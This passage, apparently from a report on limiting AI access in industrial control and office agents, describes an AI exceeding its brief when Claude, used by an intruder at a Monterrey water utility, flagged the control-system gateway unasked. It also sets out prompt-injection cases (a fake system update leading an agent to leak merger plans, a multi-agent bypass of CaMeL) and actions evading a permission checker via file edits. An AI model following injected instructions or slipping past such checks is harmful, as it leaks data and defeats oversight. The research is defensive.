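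Both of those AIs ran a single function, and Evonik's smaller fall in steam use also came from a single process. The companies measured their own results, and a plant that was badly run before will show a larger improvement. Even at face value, these results are evidence that AI can run one process well, but they provide little evidence of the extra value of running all the processes together, which would have to justify the broader control. Running them together probably adds some value, because one unit may be able to use another's waste heat, and a model with data from only one unit can't coordinate that.

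The nine agencies illustrate the business case with a fictional owner of an industrial generator, who wants an AI to warn of failures 30 days ahead. The owner's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. The AI needs the generator's sensor readings and maintenance records, but it doesn't need to operate the generator. The stated risk is that the owner replaces a part too early.

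The owner also requires false alarms to be rare, but even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real failures. A company with 200 generators, each of which fails once in five years, has 40 failures a year. If a model checks every generator daily and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of those checks, it will produce 73 false alarms a year. Each one requires a technician's visit while the AI only advises, but would cause an outage if the AI could stop the generators itself.

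### The agencies' advice

The advice is voluntary. NSA (2025) summarizes part of it as a rule that owners should add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Several of the agencies' warnings concern AI systems with broad access or control.

To build a plant-wide model, an owner has to collect data that used to stay in separate control rooms. The agencies warn that attackers can use this centralised data to plan more targeted physical damage. They are most worried about engineering records, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents, which remain valuable for years. Pressure and voltage readings go out of date quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces for much longer. Compilation makes the problem worse because records that are fairly harmless separately can be combined. For example, a list of a town's pumps and a maintenance calendar together show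 the days on which the town has no spare pump.

The agencies also conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. This wording is strong for a document in which the agencies mostly ask owners to consider things. It is still difficult to separate safety decisions from other decisions. A model that adjusts a temperature to save steam is making an economic decision, but if it keeps the equipment close to its limits, the safety system will activate more often.

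The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI and give it no standing access to plant systems. The plant sends selected readings to an outside AI through a one-way link or a holding area that staff can audit. An intruder who takes over that AI gets the readings but can't send commands to the plant. The intruder could still give operators bad recommendations, much as someone who rewrote Lilli's prompts could have misled McKinsey's consultants. The owner also gives up the kind of savings Google made, unless operators apply the AI's recommendations by hand.

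Where an AI does control equipment, the agencies want a person who can intervene, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also want operators to be able to return to older automation or manual control, and to decide in advance what threshold should trigger that switch. CISA and its co-authors also warn that some suppliers now build AI into equipment that may need an internet connection to work, so replacing a worn-out controller can open a new path into the plant. They advise buyers to find out what the AI does and to insist on being able to turn it off.

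### The 1,500 MW threshold

North American grid regulators have for years used a figure for how much one system should control, which the guidance lacks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. One standard, CIP-002, sorts the grid's computer systems into high, medium and low impact, and systems in the higher categories must meet more security requirements.

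NERC's *CIP-002-8* is the latest version. Under its criterion 2.1, a power plant's computer system has medium impact if it meets two conditions:

1. The generating units at that location can together produce at least 1,500 MW for a single interconnection, meaning one of the large networks whose generators run in step.
2. Several units share the system, and it could, within 15 minutes, disrupt a combination of units that adds up to at least 1,500 MW.

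The second condition gives owners a reason to split control. Take a plant with four 500 MW units:

| Control systems | Most capacity one system can affect | Rating under criterion 2.1 |
|---|---:|---|
| One for all four units | 2,000 MW | Medium |
| One for three units, one for the fourth | 1,500 MW | Medium for the first |
| Two for two units each | 1,000 MW | Not medium |

By choosing the last arrangement, the owner avoids the medium-impact requirements, provided no other criterion applies, and halves the worst single loss.

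FERC issued its *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) on 19 March. The new version can't take effect before a related set of revisions, which take effect on 1 April 2028 according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The version now in force already has the 1,500 MW threshold, and owners have planned around it for more than a decade.

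*Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012) cautioned that owners who split their systems would exchange an expensive but predictable compliance process for an open-ended analysis of whether the systems were really separate. Alrich (2015), a consultant on the standards, advised that auditors would presume a large plant's systems had medium impact unless the owner proved otherwise every year. He still recommended splitting as good practice for security and reliability.

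Some people in the industry regard the split as a loophole, since the same plant ends up with fewer obligations. Alrich (2018) calls this a misconception, and he has a good case. The rule is meant to limit how much generation one compromise can take offline, and an owner who divides control has done that directly. A revision request posted by NERC makes the related point that splitting control lets a company concentrate its security spending where it matters most.

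An AI could undo the split. If the owner of the 2,000 MW plant adds an optimiser that can send commands to both control systems, the optimiser is a shared system that could affect all four units within 15 minutes, so it would seem to meet both conditions. The owner would then have to decide whether the fuel savings justified complying with the medium-impact requirements. Those requirements probably wouldn't apply to an optimiser that only makes recommendations, which gives owners a reason to choose the more cautious design.

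The standard sets different thresholds for other functions. A system that automatically disconnects customers to protect the grid, without a human operator starting it, is rated medium impact at 300 MW or more. A control centre that balances supply and demand is rated high impact at 3,000 MW of generation or more.

### What a threshold misses

Criterion 2.1 counts capacity at one location. Ten 1,400 MW plants with different owners would each fall below its threshold, but a supplier with remote access to all ten could affect 14,000 MW. FERC recognised this kind of gap in Order No. 918 (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the grid's computer systems are rated low impact, and the commission accepted that a coordinated attack on many of them could do much more harm than their individual ratings indicate.

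The order therefore approved three new protections for low-impact systems. Owners must verify the identity of remote users, protect login details as they cross the network, and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that detecting an intruder is of limited use unless owners must respond within a set time. FERC left that to later guidance, noting that owners must already have incident response plans.

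The gap is wider for rooftop solar power, where there may be no professional operator to regulate. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. It usually also connects the installation to the manufacturer's cloud service, which lets the manufacturer change settings or install new software. In *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV tried to measure how much capacity each manufacturer could reach.

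DNV simulated the European grid and found that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts (GW) could have significant effects. It also assumed that manufacturers could reach 70% of the inverters they shipped to Europe from 2015 to 2023. Huawei shipped 114 GW in that period, so on this assumption it could reach about 80 GW.

The study counts seven manufacturers with access to more than 10 GW and thirteen with more than 5 GW, but its own shipment figures support only six and twelve. The extra manufacturer in each count may be the category "all others", which combines the smaller firms. The correction hardly affects the argument, because it still leaves at least twelve companies with access to more than 3 GW.

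The 3 GW figure is more doubtful. In 2023 the European grid lost 2.66 GW at once when two French nuclear plants tripped, and its frequency fell only from 50 hertz to about 49.88, well above the level at which automatic systems start disconnecting customers. A loss of 3 GW is just 13% larger. DNV is more concerned about deliberate manipulation, which could disturb the voltage enough to make other equipment disconnect itself. It admits that nobody knows how well existing protections would work. The detailed results are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't check them.

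Some of DNV's assumptions overstate the danger and others understate it. DNV treated any remote access as full control, although many brands restrict it. It also assumed that fewer small installations are online than the 90% or more it thinks really are. Solar output varies with daylight, so a manufacturer that can reach 10 GW of inverters might control 3 GW of actual output on a dull morning and none at night. Real attacks have been tiny by comparison. PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’* mentions one in 2025 that affected 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis.

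SolarPower Europe wants the EU to limit remote control above a critical threshold, including control through software updates, by companies outside the EU and other trusted jurisdictions. This would address the risk of a foreign government coercing a manufacturer, and it would also help European manufacturers compete with Chinese ones. It would do little to stop an intruder who broke into SMA, a German manufacturer that could remotely control 21 GW on the same assumptions.

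A limit on the capacity behind any one credential would give every manufacturer, wherever it was based, a reason to split its inverters into separate groups. With a 3 GW limit, Huawei would need at least 27 groups. It would also have to stop sending new software to all of them at once, or one bad update could still reach the full 80 GW.

### An attack and an accident

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. After spending months inside the companies' networks, they used the companies' own control systems to disconnect some 30 substations within about half an hour. The outages lasted between one and six hours. The intruders had also damaged the remote controls, so staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months afterwards.

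On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs with deep access on its customers' computers, accidentally sent out a faulty update for Windows machines. The update made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, often in person, and it took about ten days to bring nearly all the affected computers back.

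Those computers made up less than 1% of the world's Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many important organisations had given the same supplier, CrowdStrike, the same kind of access, and it updated them all together. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it would probably have found the fault before updating the rest. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged updates.

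The crash mostly affected office, airline and hospital computers, few of which controlled machinery. An AI supplier whose model ran hundreds of plants could cause the same kind of failure by releasing a new version. That failure might be harder to notice, because a model that had become slightly worse at judging pressure would keep running, unlike a crashed computer.

### The Monterrey water utility

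The intruders in Ukraine needed months to learn the systems they had entered, but AI may shorten that time. In January 2026, during a campaign against Mexican government bodies, an unidentified attacker entered the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, a security company that helped investigate, describes how the attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the findings.

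The attacker asked Claude to explore the network. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems, recognised its purpose and recommended it as a priority target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* stresses that the attacker had not asked it to look for control systems. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the control systems.

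In the Purdue model, the attacker was at level 4 and did not cross the boundary below it. Dragos saw no new industrial attack techniques, and it says that AI systems attacking plants on their own don't match what it observes in real cases. Dragos sells industrial security products, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound worse.

The case is more worrying because nothing suggests that the attacker understood industrial systems, yet Claude identified the gateway within hours. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, concludes that AI widens the pool of people who can target control systems. Many plants have been protected partly because the people who broke into their office networks didn't understand the control systems. If the utility had given an office AI standing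 access to its pumps, the attacker would have had a second and perhaps easier way in.

### Switching back to manual control

Ukraine's distributors recovered within hours because their substations still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. It also helps if the company that operates equipment is not the one that makes or services it. The wind turbine maker Nordex cut its remote connections during an attack in March 2022, and the service company Deutsche Windtechnik did the same during an attack that April. SolarPower Europe reports that the wind farms kept running because other companies operated them.

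A fallback also needs enough people. If $n$ sites need a visit, and $c$ crews can each restore $r$ sites an hour, the work takes about

$$T = \frac{n}{c\,r}$$

hours. Ten crews that each restore one substation an hour could deal with 30 substations in three hours. If the company had relied on automation and kept only two crews, the same job would take 15 hours. With one AI running 300 substations and two crews left, it would take more than six days of continuous work.

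Plant-wide AI raises $n$ because one fault can reach more sites. It tends to lower $c$ because one of its attractions is needing fewer operators per plant. It can also lower $r$ because people forget how to do work they no longer practise, a risk that CISA and its co-authors raise too. An owner can keep crews and hold regular drills without the AI, but doing so uses up some of the savings that paid for the AI.

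### Accidents from divided control

Divided control helped cause the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. The valve and the pump had separate paperwork. Gas escaped and exploded, and two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire, partly because their managers were reluctant to shut down without permission from shore.

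Power grids have had similar failures. In August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and for well over an hour its operators didn't realise that their lines were failing. Neighbouring operators each saw only part of the problem. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In November 2006 a German grid company switched off a line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass, without properly accounting for the safety settings its neighbour used on a connecting line. Europe's grid split into three parts and more than 15 million households lost power.

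These cases are a serious argument for giving an AI a view of the whole system. On Piper Alpha, an AI that read both sets of paperwork could have warned the crew before they touched the pump. In Ohio and Germany, operators who could see across company boundaries would have had a much better chance of acting in time. Most of this help requires only read access. A grid-wide AI could warn every control room without being able to operate any switches, although it would need the sort of centralised data the nine agencies worry about.

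Warnings aren't always enough, because people may not act on them in time. Operators on platforms near Piper Alpha could see the fire and still kept pumping, and the final collapse of the grid in 2003 took only minutes, too fast for people to agree on a response. Investigators concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron beforehand might have prevented the wider blackout, but nobody did. An automatic system with only the power to disconnect those customers could have done it. If an intruder had taken over that system, the worst direct result would have been a 1,500 MW outage in northern Ohio, compared with the roughly 61,800 MW cut off in the actual blackout.

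## Ways to divide access and what each one costs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines least privilege as the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and gives the military need-to-know rule as an example. Administrators usually apply least privilege one tool at a time. They decide whether an assistant may read the file store and whether it may send email, and software checks each call against those decisions.

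That check can approve every step of an attack whose steps are harmful only in combination. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, gave an agent an email tool and files ranging from unclassified to top secret. A user asked it to summarise a document and email the summary. The document ended with a fake system update telling the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The agent had permission to read files and to send email. Its instructions told it not to send secrets outside, but the model, GPT-4.1-mini, sent the plans in all five trials.

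Sorting permissions by type of action doesn't solve this. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes 14 cases (78% of one group) in which the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task. For example, if a user asks a banking assistant to change a scheduled payment, the assistant already has the permission an attacker needs to redirect one. The "job" whose privileges need limiting is therefore the whole task, including everything the assistant derives from what it reads.

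### Access for one task

The most direct remedy is to grant access when a task starts and withdraw it when the task ends. In the expense report example, this would have kept the employee's search history from the assistant.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a simple version of this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some material contains hidden instructions. A model read each user's request and chose which tools the agent could use. Used alone, this filter cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.0% to 72.4%. That is a worthwhile tradeoff for requests this specific, but choosing the right sources would be harder for an open-ended question such as the one about unit readiness.

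A stricter method also specifies where the values in each call should come from. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a system by Sharma and colleagues (2026) that derives the expected calls from the user's request. In tests, the system completed every benign task and raised a warning on every attack.

Access can be hard to withdraw quickly. Many access tokens expire after a set time, which suits people better than software. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 3,000 more with a token that has five minutes left, but a ten-call limit would stop it after one second. *Authorization Propagation* reports that Parakhin (2026) proved that a limit on the number of calls works however fast the agent makes them, and found 120 times fewer unauthorised operations than with time limits.

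Under either kind of limit, an agent that has saved a conclusion to its memory can use that conclusion in the next task without opening the original files. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in their survey that fully meets the need to delete or revoke such notes, so it is safer to start each sensitive task with an empty memory.

### Separate instances for separate compartments

An organisation can also run several copies of an assistant, each with its own files and memory. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, a personal agent that can serve several people through different messaging channels. Normally its conversations share one memory, so something its owner told it in private about his health could surface when his manager asked about scheduling. The researchers split the agent into four, one each for the owner's private life, his manager, his project team and an outside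 client. They allowed queries in four of the 12 directions between agents.

In the paper's example, the manager's agent asks whether the owner, Alex, is free that week. The private agent drafts an answer that mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress about a failed pitch. A model checks the draft and rejects it because it gives reasons as well as times. The private agent then rewrites the answer using only the rejected draft and an explanation of the problem. It can't consult the files again, so it can remove details but has no new ones to add. The manager learns that Alex is busy from Tuesday to Wednesday and on Thursday evening, and free on Friday afternoon.

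The researchers acknowledge that the model checking drafts can miss a cleverly worded medical detail. They used a firmer rule for the outside client, who can receive project data only if the system has a record of a vice president's approval. Ordinary software looks for that record, so the agents can't get around the rule by rephrasing an answer.

With separation, the owner loses the connections between compartments. Each channel that restores some of them needs rules about what may pass through it. This arrangement works well for booking a meeting, because the manager doesn't need the reasons, but it would be of little use to an investigator whose question depends on them.

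### One request through a system of labels

Information-flow control lets an assistant combine data but restricts where the results can go. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early version, a computer system called ADEPT that gave each new file the highest classification of anything read while making it. Newer systems can keep more detail. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. In a strict version of such a system, a result $z$ that depends on $x$ and $y$ gets the labels

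$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(x) \cup \text{sources}(y),$$
$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

The result keeps every source, but only people who may read both inputs may read it.

Suppose an army purchasing officer asks an assistant to check that a supplier's quote covers the gearboxes the vehicles need, and then to ask the supplier whether the price includes shipping.

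1. The assistant opens the quote. Its source is the supplier, and anyone may read it.
2. It opens the maintenance records and counts six vehicles waiting for gearboxes. Only logistics staff may read these records.
3. It compares the two and concludes that the quote is sufficient. The conclusion has both sources, and only logistics staff may read it.
4. The software checks that the officer belongs to the logistics staff, then displays the conclusion.
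5. The assistant drafts an email to the supplier: "Does your price include shipping?" The model had both documents in front of it when it wrote this, so the draft gets the same labels as the conclusion.
6. The assistant tries to send the email. The software finds that the supplier isn't on the logistics staff and blocks it.

Step 6 would have prevented a leak if the quote had contained a hidden instruction to send the supplier the maintenance records. Here it blocks a harmless question, because the labels depend on what the model had read, not on what it wrote. The officer could approve the email by hand or start a new task in which the assistant sees only the quote.

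Palumbo and colleagues tested a looser rule on the merger plans. It blocks an external email only if the message depends on both sensitive data and material from an untrusted source. In all five trials, this rule and two versions based on clearances each stopped the theft and let the agent email an internal report. Five trials of one attack give little evidence of how often the rules would block honest work. The looser rule would also have blocked the purchasing officer's question, because an outsider wrote the quote.

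### What labels cost in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues also compared defences on AgentDojo, running a GPT-4o agent through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps keep a model on task.

| Defence added | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
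|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Labels on everything read | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Checks on each action's origin | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The label system refused consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted content, so it also stopped most useful work. The checks in the last row test whether the user requested the action and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source. They permitted nearly twice as many ordinary tasks with almost the same protection. *SPA* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in another design, where labels reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

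CaMeL is designed to avoid some of this loss by separating planning from reading. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. Other software runs the program, keeps track of the labels and checks them before each tool call. An instruction hidden in a web page can corrupt a summary of that page, but it can't add a step to the program.

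According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL nearly eliminated attacks on AgentDojo in its original tests while completing a comparable share of tasks. But task completion fell more in a later study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may keep shrinking as models get better at writing the program in advance.

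The researchers also found a way past the protection, even though each agent was secure by itself. A user asked the system to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as untrusted, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as its user's instructions and sent the data to the outsider as well as to Julie.

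Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with protection for each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix lowered task completion on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points. But they switched off the rules about who may read what, so their results cover only hijacked plans. AgentDojo also tests prompt injection. None of these figures measures how well a defence stops an assistant from drawing a sensitive conclusion from permitted documents.

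### Rules about a task's history

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that can enforce rules a list of labels can't express, such as "the supervisor must have approved this particular request". It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with arrows to whatever depends on it. Before the agent acts, FORGE follows the arrows backward and applies written rules to everything that led to the action. If a rule forbids the action, the software blocks it regardless of what the model has concluded.

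*Authorization Propagation* reports that an earlier version raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93% across leading models. The October 2026 version of the study reports that enforcement can also help agents complete tasks. In simulated airline customer service, agents succeeded at 81.5% of tasks with the monitor and 74.7% without it. In retail, the gain was about one percentage point. The monitor gives a reason when it blocks an action, so an agent that has broken a rule can correct itself.

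These policies ran to hundreds of lines, but customer service is a favourable test because an airline already knows its rules on refunds and baggage.

Another experiment used five specialised agents that consulted a database of drug labels. Each agent was supposed to get approval before searching, and approval for one session did not carry over to the next. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials. With the monitor, they made none and still got every answer right, though the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59. The experiment shows that a monitor can enforce the approval step. It does not show that an approver would refuse a bad request, because the agents obtained approval by calling another piece of software.

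A monitor also has to see every action. FORGE covers the usual routes, such as tool calls and common kinds of web request, but a program that opened its own network connection could bypass it. *Authorization Propagation* cites a study of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something escaped the checker because the agent carried them out by editing files.

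### When labels spread to everything

Labels tend to accumulate, a problem computer scientists call label creep. If 2% of an organisation's documents are sensitive and an agent keeps the label of everything it reads, the chance that its work is restricted is 33% after 20 documents chosen at random and 87% after 100. Persistent memory makes an agent useful but worsens label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem without a language model. They generated thousands of tasks of up to 20 tool calls and counted how many calls were restricted. Dividing a task among more agents reduced that number, because an agent stays unrestricted until something sensitive reaches it. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced it.

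Direct links between agents worked better than a central coordinator, which picks up the label of everything that passes through it. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, the share of restricted calls was about five percentage points higher with a coordinator than with an ideal layout. But if every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal layout left some work restricted, and the researchers conclude that systems need a safe way to remove labels.

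More precise tracking is one way to do that. *Sightline* (2026) tries to identify which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. With a small open model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. That would unblock many harmless emails to suppliers, but a 3.9% chance of losing a necessary label may be too high when the label protects the name of an undercover source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses graded labels, which would estimate how much an output reveals about each input, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

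### Budgets on questions

A budget limits how much a user or an agent can extract in a given period. If Chelsea Manning's account had been able to open only 200 cables a day, copying all 251,287 would have taken almost three and a half years. FORGE can enforce a similar rule on coding agents. Once an agent has changed 1,000 lines without a security scan, the monitor blocks further edits until a scan succeeds.

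Budgets are much weaker against someone who needs only a few documents. Three were enough to infer the deployment to Norway. An attacker can also divide questions among several accounts, as the two analysts who compared salary totals did. An assistant that reads 5,000 reports to write one legitimate summary would exceed a limit designed for a person. Counting what leaves the system instead of what the assistant reads would allow the summary, but one sentence can contain the most valuable secret in those reports.

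Differential privacy turns the budget into a mathematical guarantee for statistics about people. When $\varepsilon$ in the earlier definition is 1, one person's record can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most about 2.7. A company that wants a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 has to divide it among all its questions.

For the earlier company with 10,000 employees and a payroll of €800 million, the average noise on each payroll total is €200,000 divided by the $\varepsilon$ for that question.

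| Questions sharing a total budget of 1 | $\varepsilon$ for each | Average noise | Share of payroll |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | €200,000 | 0.025% |
| 50 | 0.02 | €10 million | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | €200 million | 25% |

An analyst who asks a few questions a month will hardly notice the noise, while an agent that sends 1,000 queries in an afternoon will get useless answers. Lahjouji and Colaco describe an alternative in which the analyst states how accurate an answer must be, and the software uses only as much of the budget as that accuracy requires. They say that how to account for a whole session of agent queries is still an open problem.

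The guarantee also covers only one person's record at a time. For a secret about 120 soldiers, such as the Norway deployment, the exponent is 120 times larger, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the guarantee gives no useful protection.

### Approval by a person

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. An agency could require an official to approve any answer that combines information from two compartments. This is the only measure here that can stop a sensitive conclusion nobody anticipated, provided the official recognises it.

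The official needs clearance for both compartments and enough time to think. *Authorization Propagation* describes a delegation system by Chen (2026) that let agents take 79.5% of actions alone, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to people. If an organisation's agents attempt 100,000 actions a day, the same referral rate would produce 6,100 requests a day. Fifty full-time approvers working without breaks would have about four minutes for each request.

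Approvers who face a queue like that will probably start approving requests by habit, though the experiments by Palumbo and colleagues did not test human approvers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to planning methods that reduce requests by steering agents away from steps that need permission. Approvers would then have more time for each request, but an agent that avoids asking may also avoid the unusual combinations that make broad access valuable.

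### Combinations nobody listed

Information-flow control is well suited to managing compilation risk, as Lahjouji and Colaco argue, but labels alone don't show when a conclusion is more sensitive than the reports behind it. When two Secret reports together identified a CIA source, a system like ADEPT would have marked the answer only Secret. Labels that record where information came from can help, but only if someone has written a rule that restricts anything derived from both kinds of report.

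Nobody could write such a rule for every combination. The 800 data sources that the Pentagon's AI office works with form 319,600 pairs and about 85 million groups of three. Most are harmless, and whether a combination is sensitive may depend on two particular sentences. Palumbo and colleagues say that if a policy leaves out a necessary condition, their monitor can't supply it. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on permissions for agents, named limits on combining data and enforcement of rules while an agent runs as the two main unsolved problems.

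The measures therefore protect against different things:

| Measure | Compilation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Access for one task | Reduces what the assistant can combine | Reduces what one hijacked task can reach |
| Separate instances | Prevents it between compartments, not within one | Yes, if stores and keys are separate too |
| Labels and history rules | Only for combinations that someone has listed | Little, except through limits on volume |
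| Budgets on questions | Little | Slows bulk copying through the assistant |
| Differential privacy | Yes, for statistics about individuals | No, since the original records remain |
| Human approval | Yes, if the approver recognises the problem | Little |
| CaMeL without rules on readers | No | No |

CaMeL, in the last row, is still useful because it makes a compromise through prompt injection less likely. Clearance-filtered retrieval, covered earlier, works like separate instances for people with different clearances. Sending data out of a plant through a one-way link limits control rather than access to information. Instructions and training that make a model more discreet reduce compilation but offer no guarantee. Most of these measures do not protect against someone who breaks into the database directly, as CodeWall did at McKinsey.

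### Copies of one model

Separate instances give less protection if they share a weakness. In the earlier comparison, splitting ten compartments between two systems halved the average number of exposed pairs, but that result assumed the systems failed independently. If both are copies of one model and the same message tricks both, the attacker can in the worst case connect all 45 pairs again, even though the owner has given up 25 of those connections.

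Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. Without CaMeL, the attacks in their benchmark succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. This is only indirect evidence about shared flaws, because the researchers did not test whether an attack that worked on one copy also worked on another. An attacker would also need a way to get the message to both copies.

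Using different models makes a shared failure less likely, but it may mean protecting one compartment with a weaker model. An owner who paired GPT-5.5 with GPT-4.1 for variety would have made half of the compartments much easier to attack. It is safer to rely on limits that hold even after a model has been tricked. In the CaMeL tests, the privileged and quarantined roles used the same model, so they presumably had the same weaknesses. A hidden instruction could still trick the quarantined copy, but that copy had no tools to carry it out.

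## Deciding how much access is worth granting

Every way of dividing access involves a tradeoff, so the system's owner still has to decide which connections are worth having. Usually a team asks to add one more database or tool, and the owner has to compare how much it would add to the system's value with how much it would add to the expected loss.

Suppose a system has a yearly chance $p$ of a compromise that would cost its owner $L$. A new connection raises the system's yearly value by $\Delta B$, the possible loss by $\Delta L$ and perhaps the chance of a compromise by $\Delta p$. It is worth adding if

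$$\Delta B > p\,\Delta L + \Delta p\,(L + \Delta L).$$

The first term on the right is the expected harm from the new material itself. The second, which is easier to overlook, covers the possibility that the connection makes a compromise more likely, which would also endanger everything the system could already reach.

Suppose an assistant reads nine closed archives, which form 36 pairs. Each pair is worth 1 a year to the owner, who would lose 60 for each pair exposed in a compromise. The chance of a compromise is 1% a year. A tenth archive would add nine pairs, worth 9 a year, and raise the expected annual loss by 5.4, so the owner should connect it.

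If the tenth source is a public inbox, anyone can send the assistant hidden instructions. Suppose this raises the chance of a compromise from 1% to 1.5%. Adding the inbox then raises the expected loss from 21.6 to 40.5, an increase of 18.9, while the benefit is still 9. Even if the chance rose only to 1.14%, the added loss would exceed the benefit.

The test works for functions, such as sending email or opening a valve, as well as for sources.

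### Ten compartments, joined or split

The same prices can be used to compare one system that reads ten compartments with two systems that read five each. The joint system can connect 45 pairs. At a 1% chance of a compromise, it is worth

$$45 - 0.01 \times 45 \times 60 = 18$$

a year. The two halves can connect only 20 pairs. If each has a 1% chance of a compromise and they fail independently, they expose $20p + 25p^2 = 0.2025$ pairs a year on average, as in the earlier comparison. The halves are worth

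$$20 - 0.2025 \times 60 \approx 8.$$

Joining all ten compartments is the best choice here, and splitting them into two halves would never be best, however much harm an exposed pair does. Joining a pair adds 1 unit of benefit and raises its chance of exposure from 0.01% to 1%. If exposure does less than about 101 units of harm, joining is worthwhile for all 45 pairs. If it does more, joining isn't worthwhile for any of them, and the owner should keep all ten compartments apart.

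The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | One joint system | Two halves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every system has a 1% chance, and the halves fail independently | 18 | 8 |
| The larger prize raises the joint system's chance to 2% | −9 | 8 |
| The halves share a flaw and always fall together, at 1% | 18 | −7 |
| Harm grows with the square of the number of exposed pairs | −77 | 7 |

If attackers prefer more valuable targets, the joint system doesn't have to be twice as likely to be breached for splitting to be the better choice. A chance above about 1.4% is enough.

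A shared flaw lets the attacker recombine the halves, which makes splitting worse than joining. The result could be worse than −7, because an attacker who knows about the flaw will see the two halves as one large prize. If that raises the chance to 2%, the halves are worth −34.

The last row assumes that exposing $n$ pairs does $6n^2$ in harm, so losing one half, with its 10 pairs, still does 600, but losing all 45 pairs does 12,150. Undercover officers' identities are closer to this case, while payment cards are closer to the first row.

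An owner who wants to justify splitting access between two systems therefore has to argue either that a system with more access attracts more attacks or that harm grows faster than the number of items exposed. Both arguments hold only if the two systems usually fail separately.

### What the model leaves out

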